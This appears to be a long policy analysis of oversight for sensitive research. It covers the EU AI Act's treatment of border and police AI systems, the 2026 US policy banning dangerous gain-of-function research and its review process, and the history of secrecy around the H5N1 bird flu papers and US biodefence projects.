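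Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, examine their data for bias, keep technical documentation, and make human oversight possible (Articles 9–15). The omnibus added Article 4a, which lets them process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, when strictly necessary to find and correct bias. Article 4a already applies, so a company preparing a system for sale can compare error rates between ethnic groups. But the article bars other parties from accessing the sensitive data, which could make the test difficult to repeat independently.

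For most border and police systems, the provider itself checks whether it has met the Act's requirements. Under Article 43, only the biometric ones of these systems, such as face recognition, may need an assessment by an outside body.

### The fundamental-rights impact assessment

Article 27 requires a public authority to assess the effect on fundamental rights before it first uses a high-risk system. The border authority would have to describe how and how often it will use the software, which groups the software could affect, and how it could harm them. It would also have to explain how staff will oversee the system, what they will do if the harm occurs, and how people can complain.

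The assessment required by Article 27 goes further than a general promise of fairness, because the authority has to consider a particular border and its own guards. However, the authority that wants the system also writes the assessment. It must send the results to the market surveillance authority but does not need its approval, and Article 27 does not require it to consult the people affected.

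The omnibus made the assessment easier to complete. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), authorities may reuse parts of the data protection assessment they must already carry out, and the Commission's AI Office will provide a questionnaire. However, data protection assessments may include little about harms such as a failure to rescue someone in distress.

### The non-public register

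Article 49 requires providers to register high-risk systems in an EU database, and public authorities to register their use. Most of the database is public, but police, migration and border systems go into a secure non-public section that only the Commission and certain national authorities may read, according to the European Commission's *Article 49*. Under Article 74(8), these national authorities are the market surveillance authorities for such systems, and they must be data protection authorities or bodies with similar independence. For systems that EU bodies such as Frontex use, Article 3(48) gives this role to the European Data Protection Supervisor, which should presumably have access too.

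The entries in this section also contain less information. Statewatch's *Annex II* marks the fields that do not apply to police, migration and border systems, and Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 9* lists the fields for real-world tests.

| Information | Other high-risk systems | Police, migration and border systems |
|---|---|---|
| Names of the provider and system, and its purpose | Public | Non-public section |
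| The data the system uses and how it works | Public | Not registered |
| Instructions for use | Public | Not registered |
| Summary of a public authority's fundamental-rights assessment | Public | Not registered |
| Summary of the plan for a real-world test | Closed unless the provider agrees to publish | Not registered |

Secrecy can justify closing a register entry to the public, but it does not explain why the regulator's copy omits the summary of the rights assessment. The omission may make little difference within one country, because the regulator receives the full results separately. But a data protection authority elsewhere cannot use the register to see how another country assessed the same system.

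If a provider decides that Article 6(3) exempts its border system, it must still register the system, but in the non-public section, so the public cannot see which border tools providers have exempted. The entry also omits which exemption the provider relies on, so the regulator must ask for the reasons.

### What applies in December 2026

Since February 2025, the Act has banned certain practices, including some kinds of social scoring and crime prediction, but it does not ban border surveillance in general. The main duties for high-risk systems, including the rights assessment, will not apply to the border software until 2 December 2027.

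Articles 49, 60 and 61 were not postponed, so they have formally applied since 2 August 2026. But they concern high-risk systems, and Article 6, which defines those systems, was postponed. A company could therefore argue that it has nothing to register yet. The argument is weaker for real-world tests, because the omnibus amended Article 60 without delaying it, and because testing takes place before the duties on the finished product apply. A consortium planning a trial now would be wise to seek approval.

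The Act gives older systems more time to comply. Under Article 111(2), if a company lawfully supplies the first unit of a system before December 2027, the duties apply to that type of system only after a significant change to its design. Systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A border authority that starts using such a system in November 2027 could run it for almost three years without a rights assessment under Article 27. This gives companies a reason to supply their systems before December 2027.

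The official reason for the delay is that standards and national authorities were not ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, supports this by reporting that the standards bodies had missed two deadlines and published only one of the standards for high-risk systems.

### Is product law enough?

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, objects to the Act's "excessive demand on high-risk AI systems" and considers the omnibus changes more cosmetic than real. This criticism concerns the Act in general, but it suggests an argument against stricter oversight of research. Many prototypes never reach a border, so it may be better to regulate only those that do, when regulators can examine the finished system and its actual users instead of guessing about both.

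This argument has some merit. Providers must monitor their systems after sale and report serious incidents, which under Article 3(49) include breaches of EU law protecting fundamental rights. The funder's ethics appraisal ends with the project. From December 2027, the Act should therefore cover a period after the project that research oversight largely misses.

The EU AI Act cannot replace research oversight. Many results of the European Defence Fund will never come under the Act, because only armed forces will use them. The Act also will not cover a system that a European company sells solely for use by a border force outside the EU. Where the Act does apply, most providers assess their own compliance. No product law addresses whether the public should pay to develop a system.

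A second argument is that the Act applies too late and leaves the project's records confidential. The consortium decides early what the detector looks for, where its training images come from, and how many false alarms are acceptable. If the images came from one stretch of coast in summer, correcting this after the grant ends may require collecting new images, which nobody has budgeted for.

In practice, the delay is somewhat shorter for a company that plans to sell the system. It must later document its design choices and the origin of its data, so it has good reason to keep records from the start. At least one EU border project has already promised a report on compliance with the AI Act. The incentive to keep records is much weaker for a university partner that will never sell anything, or for a company that does not yet know whether it will.

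The complaint about the closed record is more convincing. Statewatch's *Automating authority* says the EU is building infrastructure for security AI "away from the public eye", and the non-public register fits that description. An outsider could ask the Commission for an entry under Regulation 1049/2001, the law on public access to EU documents, but the Commission would probably cite the exception for public security, which no public interest can override. Even a successful request would reveal little, since the entry omits how the system works and whom it may harm. The Act also doesn't open the project's restricted deliverables to the public.

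Under Article 77, equality bodies and other public authorities that protect fundamental rights can obtain documents from the market surveillance authority when they need them for their work. The omnibus requires the market surveillance authority to get the documents from the company or the border authority if necessary. When a police or migration authority develops its own system, however, Article 78 requires the technical documentation to stay on that authority's premises and allows only regulators' staff with a suitable security clearance to read it.

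An equality body must also know that a system exists before it can ask about it, and it has no access to the non-public register. The Commission could send each body the name and purpose of every system registered in its country, without publishing anything.

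## How the US rules for dual-use biology work

The US rules for dangerous biology apply from the grant application onwards, a stage the EU AI Act mostly leaves out. They cover research that is dual-use in the sense that it could do both good and harm, such as an experiment that could help improve a vaccine but could also produce a more dangerous germ. In July 2026 the government replaced four overlapping policies with one, which bars federal money for the riskiest experiments and sends doubtful proposals to a single review body.

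### From advice to a ban

In 2004 a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, published *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*. The report described seven "experiments of concern", including those that would make a vaccine ineffective or help a germ spread or escape detection. The committee wanted experts to review such work before it began. The government set up the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) the same year, but the board could only give advice.

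Firmer rules came after a dispute over bird flu. According to Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research*, scientists announced in 2011 that they had made a form of the H5N1 virus that could pass between mammals, and researchers on the virus then voluntarily stopped work until January 2013. Meanwhile, in March 2012, the government issued its first policy on dual-use research of concern (DURC), its term for research that others could readily misuse to cause serious harm. The policy required federal agencies to look for such research among the projects they funded.

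A companion policy from September 2014 gave universities and other institutions their own duties. Federally funded scientists who worked with any of 15 listed agents, including bird flu and Ebola, had to alert their institution to possible dual-use problems, according to *Dangerous Research Regs Released* in The Scientist.

Gain-of-function research had separate rules. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025) defines gain of function as any genetic mutation that gives an organism a new or enhanced ability, so the term covers much harmless biology. The government was worried about the small part of this research that could make a germ more likely to cause a pandemic. Under a 2017 framework, a panel at the health department reviewed such proposals before they could receive funding. According to the magazine Reason (2025), the panel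 considered only a handful of experiments and let almost all of them go ahead unchanged.

In May 2024 the government merged these policies. The new rules covered more experiments than the old ones, but fewer than a 2023 proposal that had alarmed many scientists, according to Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies*. COGR, an association of research universities, expected that institutions would have to evaluate substantially more projects. But funding agencies still decided which experiments needed the tougher review, and Reason regards this as the policy's main weakness.

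The merged policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, according to the U.S. government's *Implementation Guidance for the United States Government Policy for Oversight* (2024). One day earlier, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which called for a replacement policy within 120 days and introduced the category of dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research. Agencies had to suspend such research in the meantime.

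The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest public funder of biomedical research, carried out the order in June 2025. Its notice, quoted by the University of Maine, ended support for such projects in "countries of concern" and in foreign countries without adequate oversight, and suspended the rest. The Washington Examiner's *NIH terminates risky ‘gain of function’ research ‘effective immediately’* reports that grant holders had until 30 June, less than two weeks after the notice, to check their own work.

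### What counts as dangerous gain-of-function research

The U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) is a 12-page document dated 20 July 2026. It defines DGOF research by two conditions. The work must seek, achieve or have a substantial risk of achieving at least one of seven outcomes, and it must be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences". The outcomes are:

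1. making a biological agent's effects more harmful, which includes creating mirror organisms
2. disrupting a beneficial immune response to the agent, or the effectiveness of immunisation against it
3. making the agent resistant to useful preventive measures or treatments, or harder to detect
4. making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to disseminate
5. changing which species or tissues it can infect
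6. making a human, animal or plant population more susceptible to it
7. generating or recreating an eradicated or extinct agent.

Mirror organisms are hypothetical microbes whose molecules are mirror images of those in natural life. In theory they could threaten all life on Earth, but some scientists consider a ban premature, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of a Science article.

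The rest of the list follows the seven outcomes in the 2012 DURC policy almost word for word. The 2012 policy covered only 15 agents, and a match with the list led to a review. Now a match can lead to a ban, and the policy covers any microorganism that can harm a living thing or spoil food, water or equipment. Read literally, that includes bread mould, so the condition about societal consequences has to exclude nearly all ordinary microbiology.

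The policy gives examples of this condition, such as an outbreak that fills hospitals until the health system stops working properly, or trade losses in an important farm commodity. It also mentions an "information hazard", meaning that knowledge alone could cause the damage.

DGOF research cannot receive federal money. The policy has a separate category, potential DGOF research, for work that "could potentially result in" one of the outcomes and could have the same serious consequences. The government can fund this work if the independent third-party review body (ITPRB) first finds that it is not DGOF research.

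The difference between potential DGOF research and DGOF research depends on probability, but the policy gives no figures. Research is potential DGOF if scientists in the field would expect the outcome with a "non-trivial likelihood", which excludes results that are technically possible but highly unlikely. It is DGOF if it carries a "substantial risk". If the relevant experts put the chance of an unwanted result at 1 in 20, one reviewer might call that non-trivial and another substantial. The first judgment would lead to review and perhaps a grant, and the second to a ban.

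The policy is also unclear about how much a project's benefits count. The definition makes no exception for useful research, but a footnote tells readers to weigh its possible contribution to medical countermeasures, such as vaccines and drugs, against its possible harm to society. A vaccine researcher could argue from this footnote that her project's benefits take it out of the banned category. A strict reviewer could reply that the policy's opening section rules out any support for DGOF research.

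### One proposal, from application to grant

Suppose a veterinary scientist at a US university wants a federal grant to study a virus that infects pigs, and one of her planned experiments might make an existing vaccine less effective.

Everyone who applies for federal life-science funding must first decide whether their work meets either definition and attest to the answer in writing, even if the work is plainly harmless. Applicants must consider "physical, technological, informational, epistemic, etc." risks as well as biological ones. The policy does not explain what an epistemic risk is.

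She concludes that her project may be potential DGOF research. She and her university's institutional review entity then write an initial analysis of the risks and benefits. The review entity must have at least five members with enough knowledge of the life sciences to judge the work, and none may have a conflict of interest. The policy encourages but does not require universities to include people from the local community.

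The university also appoints an official, the Institutional Contact for Dangerous Gain-of-Function, who certifies that its applications are accurate and truthful. The university must attest that the scientist has classified her proposal correctly. These statements carry legal risk because each grant must make compliance "material" to the government's decision to pay. That term comes from the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover three times its losses from someone who obtained money through a false statement.

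The funding agency then checks the attestations for all the proposals it is considering and looks for dangerous work that applicants missed or did not declare. If it wants to fund the pig-virus project, it asks the scientist and the university committee for a full risk–benefit assessment and a risk mitigation plan. The agency waits until this point so that the many applicants who would not have received a grant anyway don't have to do the longer paperwork.

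The mitigation plan must change the experiments so that no DGOF research takes place. It can also include cybersecurity, limits on laboratory access and early notice to journals. According to the policy, the plan must not be a way "to allow for the performance of DGOF or potential DGOF research". That wording is odd, since the ITPRB can clear potential DGOF research. The sensible reading is that the scientist must redesign the doubtful experiment, not just carry it out under tighter security.

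The agency passes both documents to the ITPRB, which should make its recommendation within 90 calendar days "to the extent practicable". The policy calls the recommendation final, but the agency still decides whether to award the grant. It could reject a project that the ITPRB had cleared, but if it funded one that the ITPRB considered DGOF research, it would presumably break the government's ban.

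### Checks after the grant begins

If the scientist gets the grant, she has to follow the approved plan. The university committee checks at least once a year that she does, and the agency must approve any changes to the plan. If the risk rises during the work, she must stop and notify the agency, which decides with the university whether the plan needs changing or the project needs another review.

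If the work may have become DGOF research, the scientist must stop immediately and notify the university and the agency within 24 hours. This stricter rule also covers projects that never went to the ITPRB, because work that everybody considered safe can still produce surprises.

For those unreviewed projects, the duty to stop begins even earlier, as soon as the research "has the potential to meet the definition of potential DGOF research". The repeated "potential" makes the threshold so vague that a cautious scientist might stop after almost any unexpected result, while another could in good faith think the rule hardly ever applies.

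The ITPRB may also audit a random sample of up to 25% of each year's negative attestations (statements that a proposal is not DGOF research), so a false statement would have at most a one-in-four chance of selection. The policy sets no minimum, so the ITPRB could audit none. How well audits deter false statements will depend mostly on the number of staff, which the policy does not mention.

Someone who deliberately gives a false negative attestation can lose current federal funding and become ineligible for federal life-science funding for up to five years. The same penalties can apply to a scientist who fails "to recognize and report unanticipated DGOF research", even without intending to deceive anyone, and the university may also be held responsible. This gives universities a strong reason to supervise their laboratories, and probably to discourage projects that come close to qualifying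 as DGOF research.

The policy only partly covers privately funded research. A university that receives federal money for life sciences must evaluate all its research in the field and report annually any DGOF or potential DGOF work funded from other sources. The ban does not apply to that work. A company that takes no federal money has no duties under the policy, but the government "strongly" encourages it to adopt similar checks and warns that failing to do so may affect later applications.

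### What the public can learn

ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a page by the health department's office for emergency preparedness, calls the ITPRB "public-facing". The ITPRB must provide the names of its officials and experts, with confirmation that they have no conflicts of interest, and publish an annual report on its recommendations.

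The annual report may leave out information that could compromise national security or the safety of research, along with business secrets, intellectual property and sensitive personal information. These exceptions resemble the grounds on which REA withholds deliverables in Europe. The policy does not require the ITPRB to state how much it left out or to describe each project separately. A report could therefore give only the number of proposals cleared and refused.

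Funding agencies send annual reports to the White House science office, the national security adviser and the budget office, but don't have to publish them. Universities' reports on privately funded work count as proprietary business information where appropriate. The 2024 policy required institutions to make their review processes public, according to COGR, but the new text does not.

Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long argued for stricter controls, gave the 2024 rules an A minus but regretted that the public would not receive detailed information about the risky research, as Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported in the New York Times.

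The policy does not create a secret category for research results. The scientist in the example could publish her findings, subject to the conditions of her grant. If a journal asks, she must describe the precautions she took. Journals "could consider" reviewing such papers more stringently but do not have to. Universities must avoid releasing information that compromises national security or the safety of research. This instruction is broad enough that a cautious university could apply it to its committee's records as well as to laboratory data.

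### The faster route

A department head can ask for a faster review if the potential benefits of the research exceed its risks and the work either responds directly to a declared health or agricultural emergency or is "critical to national security". The department must first consult the White House science office and the national security adviser. The ITPRB then has 30 days to review the work instead of 90, or less if a security matter is urgent.

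This route shortens the review, and nothing in the text states that it lifts the ban. But the condition about benefits fits poorly with the ITPRB's ordinary task, which is to decide whether a project is DGOF research. If it is not, the government may fund it without an emergency. A department might therefore argue that the route exists for projects that the ban would otherwise stop. The ITPRB's charter could settle whether the route lifts the ban.

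Outsiders may find cases under the faster review especially hard to follow, because national security is both one of the two grounds for that review and a reason the public report can omit a recommendation. Members of Congress or auditors with clearances could still ask for the file, but a university biologist could not tell from the report whether the faster review was still used only in exceptional cases.

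### Purely computational research

Scientists increasingly use AI to design proteins and other biological parts before making anything in a laboratory. The policy does not prohibit purely computational research, including developing models and software or using them to design new forms of biological agents, unless an entity of concern takes part. The normal rules apply if a proposal includes plans to create or modify an agent designed this way.

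A team could therefore receive federal money to train a model that designs viruses, as long as it did not plan to make them. A colleague who wanted to build one of the designs would have to attest to the risk and might need an ITPRB review, or might not be able to get a grant at all. Controlling the physical experiment makes sense if the main danger is a laboratory leak, but it works less well if the danger is misuse, because a design can be copied and sent abroad before anyone applies for money to build it. The policy's drafters knew of this problem, since the policy refers to information hazards.

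For now, the White House science office will only bring together officials from several agencies to monitor developments where biology and AI meet. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) notes that the policy mentions the risks without calling for a ban on using AI in hazardous biological projects. There is some reason for this caution, since it is hard to tell from a model's code which users will design a vaccine with it. But the policy could have required agencies to review the riskiest models without prohibiting them, as it does for potential DGOF research.

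### Did the government meet its deadlines?

The government dated the policy 20 July but released it on 28 July, which gives two ways of counting.

| Task | Time allowed | Counted from 20 July | Counted from 28 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agencies establish the ITPRB | 90 days | 18 October 2026 | 26 October 2026 |
| Agencies issue guidance to institutions | 120 days | 17 November 2026 | 25 November 2026 |
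| Institutions set up review entities and name officials | 180 days | 16 January 2027 | 24 January 2027 |

The policy counts its dates from its "issuance", so the earlier dates are probably right. Huxiu gives 26 October for the ITPRB. *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, from CIDRAP, an infectious-disease centre at the University of Minnesota, gives mid-November as the expected implementation date.

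It is unclear whether the government met the first two deadlines. No list of ITPRB members or agency guidance seems to have appeared by early December 2026, but agencies may have finished some of the work without announcing it yet. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), published in August, concerns a separate draft policy on laboratory biosafety and supplies neither the list nor the guidance. The deadline for institutions has not yet passed.

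A delay would not be surprising, since the policy itself came more than ten months after the executive order's 120-day deadline, which passed at the start of September 2025.

The policy also sets two deadlines for guidance. Its opening section gives departments 180 days to issue guidance suited to their own missions, while its implementation section gives funding agencies 120 days to issue guidance to institutions. These could be two separate documents, but the policy does not explain the difference. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) uses 120 days. Universities must have their own committees ready after 180 days, so they would have about two months to read the guidance and act on it under the shorter deadline, and no time under the longer one.

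Delays mostly hurt scientists with suspended projects, because NIH will lift the suspension only when both the guidance and the ITPRB exist. The policy sets no penalty for an agency that misses its deadline, even by months, although a scientist who reports a problem a day late risks her funding.

### The dispute over the definitions

The government argues that the old system was confusing and let funders judge their own projects. ASPR describes the new policy as a "single, clear standard" that replaces several complex and subjective ones. Huxiu reports that NIH director Jay Bhattacharya argued in the Wall Street Journal that funding agencies will no longer be able to judge their own projects. In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), he calls the policy the first to explicitly prohibit dangerous gain-of-function research.

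There is a good argument for a definition that does not depend on a list. The 15 agents in the 2012 policy included no coronaviruses, and a list cannot include an organism that nobody has made yet. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026), a summary for a federation of research societies, describes the change as a move towards judging research by its potential consequences.

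The new policy's text is not very clear. *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (Reardon, 2026) quotes Lipsitch, who supports tighter rules, as saying that its implementation could "range from too permissive to too restrictive". Experts had already called the wording of the 2025 executive order vague and too broad, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, and the new policy keeps much of it.

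Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, suspects the breadth is deliberate. She told Reardon she thinks the policy is meant to "put a chill on all kinds of research" on infectious diseases. According to Huxiu, she also points out that scientists cannot always predict what an experiment will produce, which is why they run it. This is a strong objection to punishing people for failing to recognise an unexpected result, but a weaker one to the duty to stop and report, which exists because results are unpredictable.

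The suspensions so far give the critics some evidence. Huxiu reports that NIH has kept 40 projects on hold since 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis. Tuberculosis is serious, but it spreads slowly and antibiotics can treat it, so scientists do not usually expect it to cause a sudden pandemic. Other suspended projects studied the antibodies that the body uses to fight deadly viruses and did not work directly with a pathogen. In July 2025 ASM (2025), the US microbiologists' society, wrote a letter on behalf of 40 organisations protesting that the suspensions were holding back treatments and diagnostic tests.

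Officials applied the order in these cases before the new definitions and the ITPRB existed, so a careful reviewer might release many of the projects. ASM also objected to the new text itself. ASM (2026) supports robust oversight but warns that stopping the broadly defined categories of research would weaken the country's response to outbreaks. Its strategy officer, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP that he would rather see investment in safe facilities and training than a ban. Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) reports that other infectious-disease and biosafety experts also fear the restrictions could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks.

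The ITPRB will be independent of any single agency's interest in a project, which improves on the earlier rules, but it will not be independent of the government that pays for the research. Funding agencies will establish it together, some of its members will be government officials, and there is no minimum number of outside members.

Creating an oversight body fully independent of the department that funds the research would require a law, as Reason points out. Senator Rand Paul has repeatedly introduced bills to create one, according to the Washington Examiner. A law would also be harder for the next president to undo than a policy the White House approved on its own authority. This matters because biologists have had to learn two new sets of federal rules in little more than two years.

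### Germany and Israel

Germany relies more on scientists' own judgement. Since 2014 the German Research Foundation and the national academy, Leopoldina, have encouraged universities and research institutes to set up local ethics committees for security-relevant research. Researchers can ask a committee for advice about a project, and their colleagues can raise concerns. The committees know the people and laboratories involved and can discuss a project while it is still easy to change. But they mostly advise, and a researcher who sees no problem may never approach one. They also cover research outside biology, so a team developing surveillance software could consult the same committee as a virologist.

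Israel's 2008 Regulation of Research into Biological Disease Agents Law requires institutions to get official authorisation to hold or study the agents on its list, whoever funds the work. It therefore applies to private laboratories that the US funding ban does not reach, although its list may omit a new organism that the US definition would cover. According to a footnote in the US policy, stopping all DGOF research, including privately funded work, would require further legislation.

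## What secrecy did to the review of biology research

Secrecy in biology can cover a result, such as the methods in a paper, or the review itself, meaning who judged the work, what evidence they had and why they decided as they did. A government can publish one and withhold the other. US officials have tried several combinations since 2001, and each let outsiders check different things.

### The H5N1 papers

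In October 2011, eight members of NSABB, the US biosecurity advisory board, received two unpublished papers on the spread of H5N1 bird flu between mammals, with instructions to destroy them after the review. Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam had led one study, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin–Madison the other. NIH had commissioned and funded both. Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu*, a reprint of a May 2012 Nature article, quotes a member of the expert panel that set the research priorities in 2006. The member recalled that the panel had paid close attention to laboratory safety but that dual-use concerns, in the benefit–harm sense, "didn't really surface".

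The board therefore had to judge work that was already finished. On 21 November it recommended that the journals publish the conclusions but share the methods and data only with approved scientists and health officials. It had never recommended a restriction before. One member, the microbiologist Arturo Casadevall, disliked redaction in principle but accepted it here because he thought the experiments were too easy to repeat. The health department accepted the advice in December.

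Officials then could not find a way to carry it out. Someone would have had to decide which scientists in which countries could see the methods, and get the material to them quickly. NIH's director, Francis Collins, told the board that export controls and other countries' freedom-of-information laws made this impossible. A foreign health ministry that received the methods might, for example, have had to release them to anyone who asked. Selective sharing could also have damaged a 2011 agreement under which countries share flu viruses and information about them. Officials in countries such as Indonesia, where H5N1 had ruined poultry farmers, saw redacting a paper as withholding it.

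By the time the board met again, on 29 and 30 March 2012, it could realistically recommend only full publication or none. Members read revised versions of the papers and questioned the researchers. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote for publishing Kawaoka's paper in full and a 12–6 vote for publishing Fouchier's. CIDRAP's *NSABB wants clarifications in Fouchier's H5N1 manuscript* reports that the board also asked for changes to Fouchier's text.

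CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies* gives the board's reasons for the reversal. The revised papers did not seem to contain information that would immediately enable someone to threaten public health. New evidence suggested that knowing specific mutations could help health officials monitor the virus in nature, though the board did not explain what that evidence was. Preparing for a pandemic also depended on countries sharing information freely.

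Some members were not persuaded. David Relman, who voted against publishing Fouchier's paper, said he had seen no new data that made the virus look less dangerous. Michael Osterholm complained in a letter to the board that the briefing was "one-sided". According to CTV News, he pointed out that members had heard how useful the data would be for monitoring bird flu, but not whether existing monitoring was good enough to use it. Amy Patterson, the NIH official who directed the board, rejected the complaints. The public knows about this argument only because someone leaked the letter.

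NIH also had an interest in the outcome. It had paid for the studies, ran the board, and funded many members' research. Michael Imperiale, a virologist on the board, admitted that the risk of upsetting his funder had crossed his mind, but said he followed his conscience in voting to publish both papers. Anthony Fauci, who led the NIH institute that funded the work, called the idea of revenge against members "preposterous".

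At the time, outsiders could check the votes and the stated reasons, but not the evidence. After publication, other scientists could judge the papers, but by then nobody could withdraw the information. The board's reversal is only weak evidence that full publication was safe. The board had learned more about the viruses, but it had also lost the option it preferred. Paul Keim, its acting chair, and several other members still favoured controlled access.

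### The Dutch export licence

The Dutch government also wanted a say over Fouchier's paper. According to slides posted by the UN's disarmament office, UNODA (2021), the government saw an export licence as the only instrument available. Export controls can cover biological knowledge, and sending a manuscript to a foreign journal can count as an export, though the EU rules exempt basic research.

Fouchier applied for the export licence under protest. Publishing without one could have brought up to six years in prison and a fine of $102,000, according to Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015). The government granted the licence in April 2012, and Erasmus Medical Center challenged the requirement in court.

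In September 2013 a district court sided with the government. According to CIDRAP's *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings*, it held that judges should interpret the exemptions strictly and that scientists may not decide for themselves whether their work is basic research. An appeal court in Amsterdam annulled that ruling in the summer of 2015 (UNODA gives the date as 22 June, Arms Control Law as 15 July). It held that the lower court should not have taken the case, because Erasmus had applied for and received a licence.

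After three years, Dutch scientists still had no binding answer on whether they needed a licence to publish similar work. The lawsuit let them read and dispute the government's legal argument, which a confidential licensing decision would not have done. But the dispute was about who may decide on publication, so it did little to help anyone judge whether publishing this particular paper was safe. A licence requirement that applies at publication also comes too late to change the experiment.

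### The health department's review panel

Under the 2017 framework, US officials made nearly the opposite choice. Scientists would publish their results as usual, but the review that allowed the work would stay confidential. The health department's panel advised on experiments expected to create, transfer or use especially dangerous "enhanced" pathogens. ASPR's *Research Reviews*, the official record, lists four projects.

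| Referred to the panel | Panel's conclusion | What the funder did |
|---|---|---|
| 2018, two bird flu projects | Acceptable with changes | Released the money in 2019, with the changes as conditions |
| 2019, part of a network of influenza centres | The part with enhanced pathogens was not acceptable as proposed | Funded only the rest |
| 2024, subject not published | The part with enhanced pathogens was not acceptable as proposed | Funded nothing |

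According to ASPR, the panel asked for changes to both projects it accepted and objected to the other two. This does not fit the claim in *The Trump Administration Misses Key Deadlines for Imposing Restrictions on Gain-of-Function Research* (Britschgi, Reason, 2025) that almost all the experiments went ahead unmodified.

Official accounts of the 2019 case conflict. GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023), a report by Congress's auditors, states that the panel found the proposal acceptable with extra safeguards, and that NIH funded it after the researchers switched to safer methods. ASPR states that the panel found the risky part unacceptable as proposed. Both may describe the same advice in different words, but outsiders cannot tell because ASPR does not publish proposals that the government did not fund.

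The total of four cases is also hard to interpret. It could mean that such research was rare, or that funders seldom asked for a review. The panel could review only what funding agencies sent it, and agencies had to send research "reasonably anticipated" to involve enhanced pathogens. GAO found that the department had never defined this phrase, and one expert told the auditors that it could mean anything from more likely than not to certain. The first three referrals all came from one NIH institute, the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID). According to the Congressional Research Service, the department did not publish how many projects, if any, agencies referred and then withdrew.

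### Why the panel stayed anonymous

The public learned of the first two approvals from the magazine Science, which reported in February 2019 that the panel had quietly approved projects from Fouchier's and Kawaoka's laboratories the year before (summarised in KFF's *Controversial experiments that could make bird flu more risky poised to resume*). Marc Lipsitch, the Harvard epidemiologist, and Thomas Inglesby, who directs a health security centre at Johns Hopkins University, protested in the Washington Post that the government had confirmed the funding only after a reporter uncovered it, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Transparency needed around potentially dangerous experiments on deadly viruses*.

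Collins replied within a week in a statement published by NIH (2019). He defended confidential reviews because they allow "candid critique" of proposals, and noted that anyone can look up funded projects in NIH's database. Officials then publicised the two projects but did not release the risk reviews, according to University of Wisconsin–Madison's *After criticism, federal officials to revisit policy for reviewing risky virus experiments*, an extract from Science.

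Officials gave further reasons for secrecy in KETR's *How Much Should The Public Be Told About Research Into Risky Viruses?* (2020), an NPR report. Federal rules protect discussions before a grant, partly to keep competitors from stealing ideas. A biosafety official at Kawaoka's university added that the review file must describe how someone could misuse the research. Health department officials told GAO that they also withheld the reviewers' names because staff had received threats over their supposed involvement in gain-of-function research.

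These are good reasons for withholding some information, but not all of it. The risk that someone will steal an idea mostly disappears once the funder has announced the grant and described the project in a public database. The department can keep descriptions of possible misuse secret and still publish its reasons for thinking the benefits justified the risk. Threats are a serious reason to protect names, but the department could still have stated how many virologists, ethicists and biosafety specialists took part.

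GAO made a similar argument, noting that NIH already publishes the selection criteria for its ordinary grant reviewers and that the department had been able to give GAO some harmless details, such as the participation of officials who regulate dangerous pathogens. But even GAO could not judge whether the panel had the right expertise, because it lacked information about the members. GAO recommended that the department publish non-sensitive information about the members' expertise and how they applied the criteria. The department had not done so by March 2025, according to GAO.

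The researchers were fairly open to disclosure. Kawaoka told NPR that NIH should disclose the review process as long as this did not endanger security or staff, and Fouchier did not mind the public seeing a "coarse outline" of his plans. Inglesby wanted people other than the funder and the scientist to have a say before the work began. He also worried about the open results because nobody had defined what the framework meant by communicating them responsibly.

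In January 2020 the department asked NSABB how to balance security and openness. Two years later it changed the assignment to a general evaluation of the policies. The argument continued inside the government during work on the 2026 policy. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who briefly advised NIH on the drafts, told Britschgi that the fights were partly about "how much does the public get to see".

The panel's successor, the ITPRB, must name its experts. ASPR says that a federally funded research and development centre (an outside organisation that works for the government under contract) will administer the ITPRB. ASPR has not yet said which centre, and it lists no cases under its heading for 2026 reviews.

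### The biodefence projects revealed in 2001

The US government kept both its classified biodefence research and the legal review of that research secret. On 4 September 2001, Judith Miller, Stephen Engelberg and William Broad revealed three such projects in the New York Times. The CIA had built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet without filling it with a live disease agent. A Pentagon agency had assembled a small germ factory from commercial equipment and run it with harmless microbes to learn whether terrorists could do the same unnoticed. The Pentagon also planned to reproduce a modified anthrax strain that Russian scientists had made, to test whether the American vaccine worked against it.

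The Biological Weapons Convention bans germ weapons but permits work with dangerous agents for protective purposes, so the vaccine test can plausibly be defended. The bomblet is harder to defend because a separate clause bans equipment designed to deliver such agents "for hostile purposes or in armed conflict", with no exception for defensive research. Officials in the Clinton administration disagreed about how this clause applied. One side could argue that a copy built for testing has no hostile purpose, and the other that the design is hostile whoever builds it.

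Government lawyers and officials with access to the projects judged whether they complied with the treaty, and the Bush administration maintained that all three did. The treaty has no inspectors who could have checked. Its members exchange annual declarations about their biodefence programmes, but the US had not declared these projects. In July 2001, weeks before the article appeared, the US also rejected a draft agreement that would have introduced visits to laboratories.

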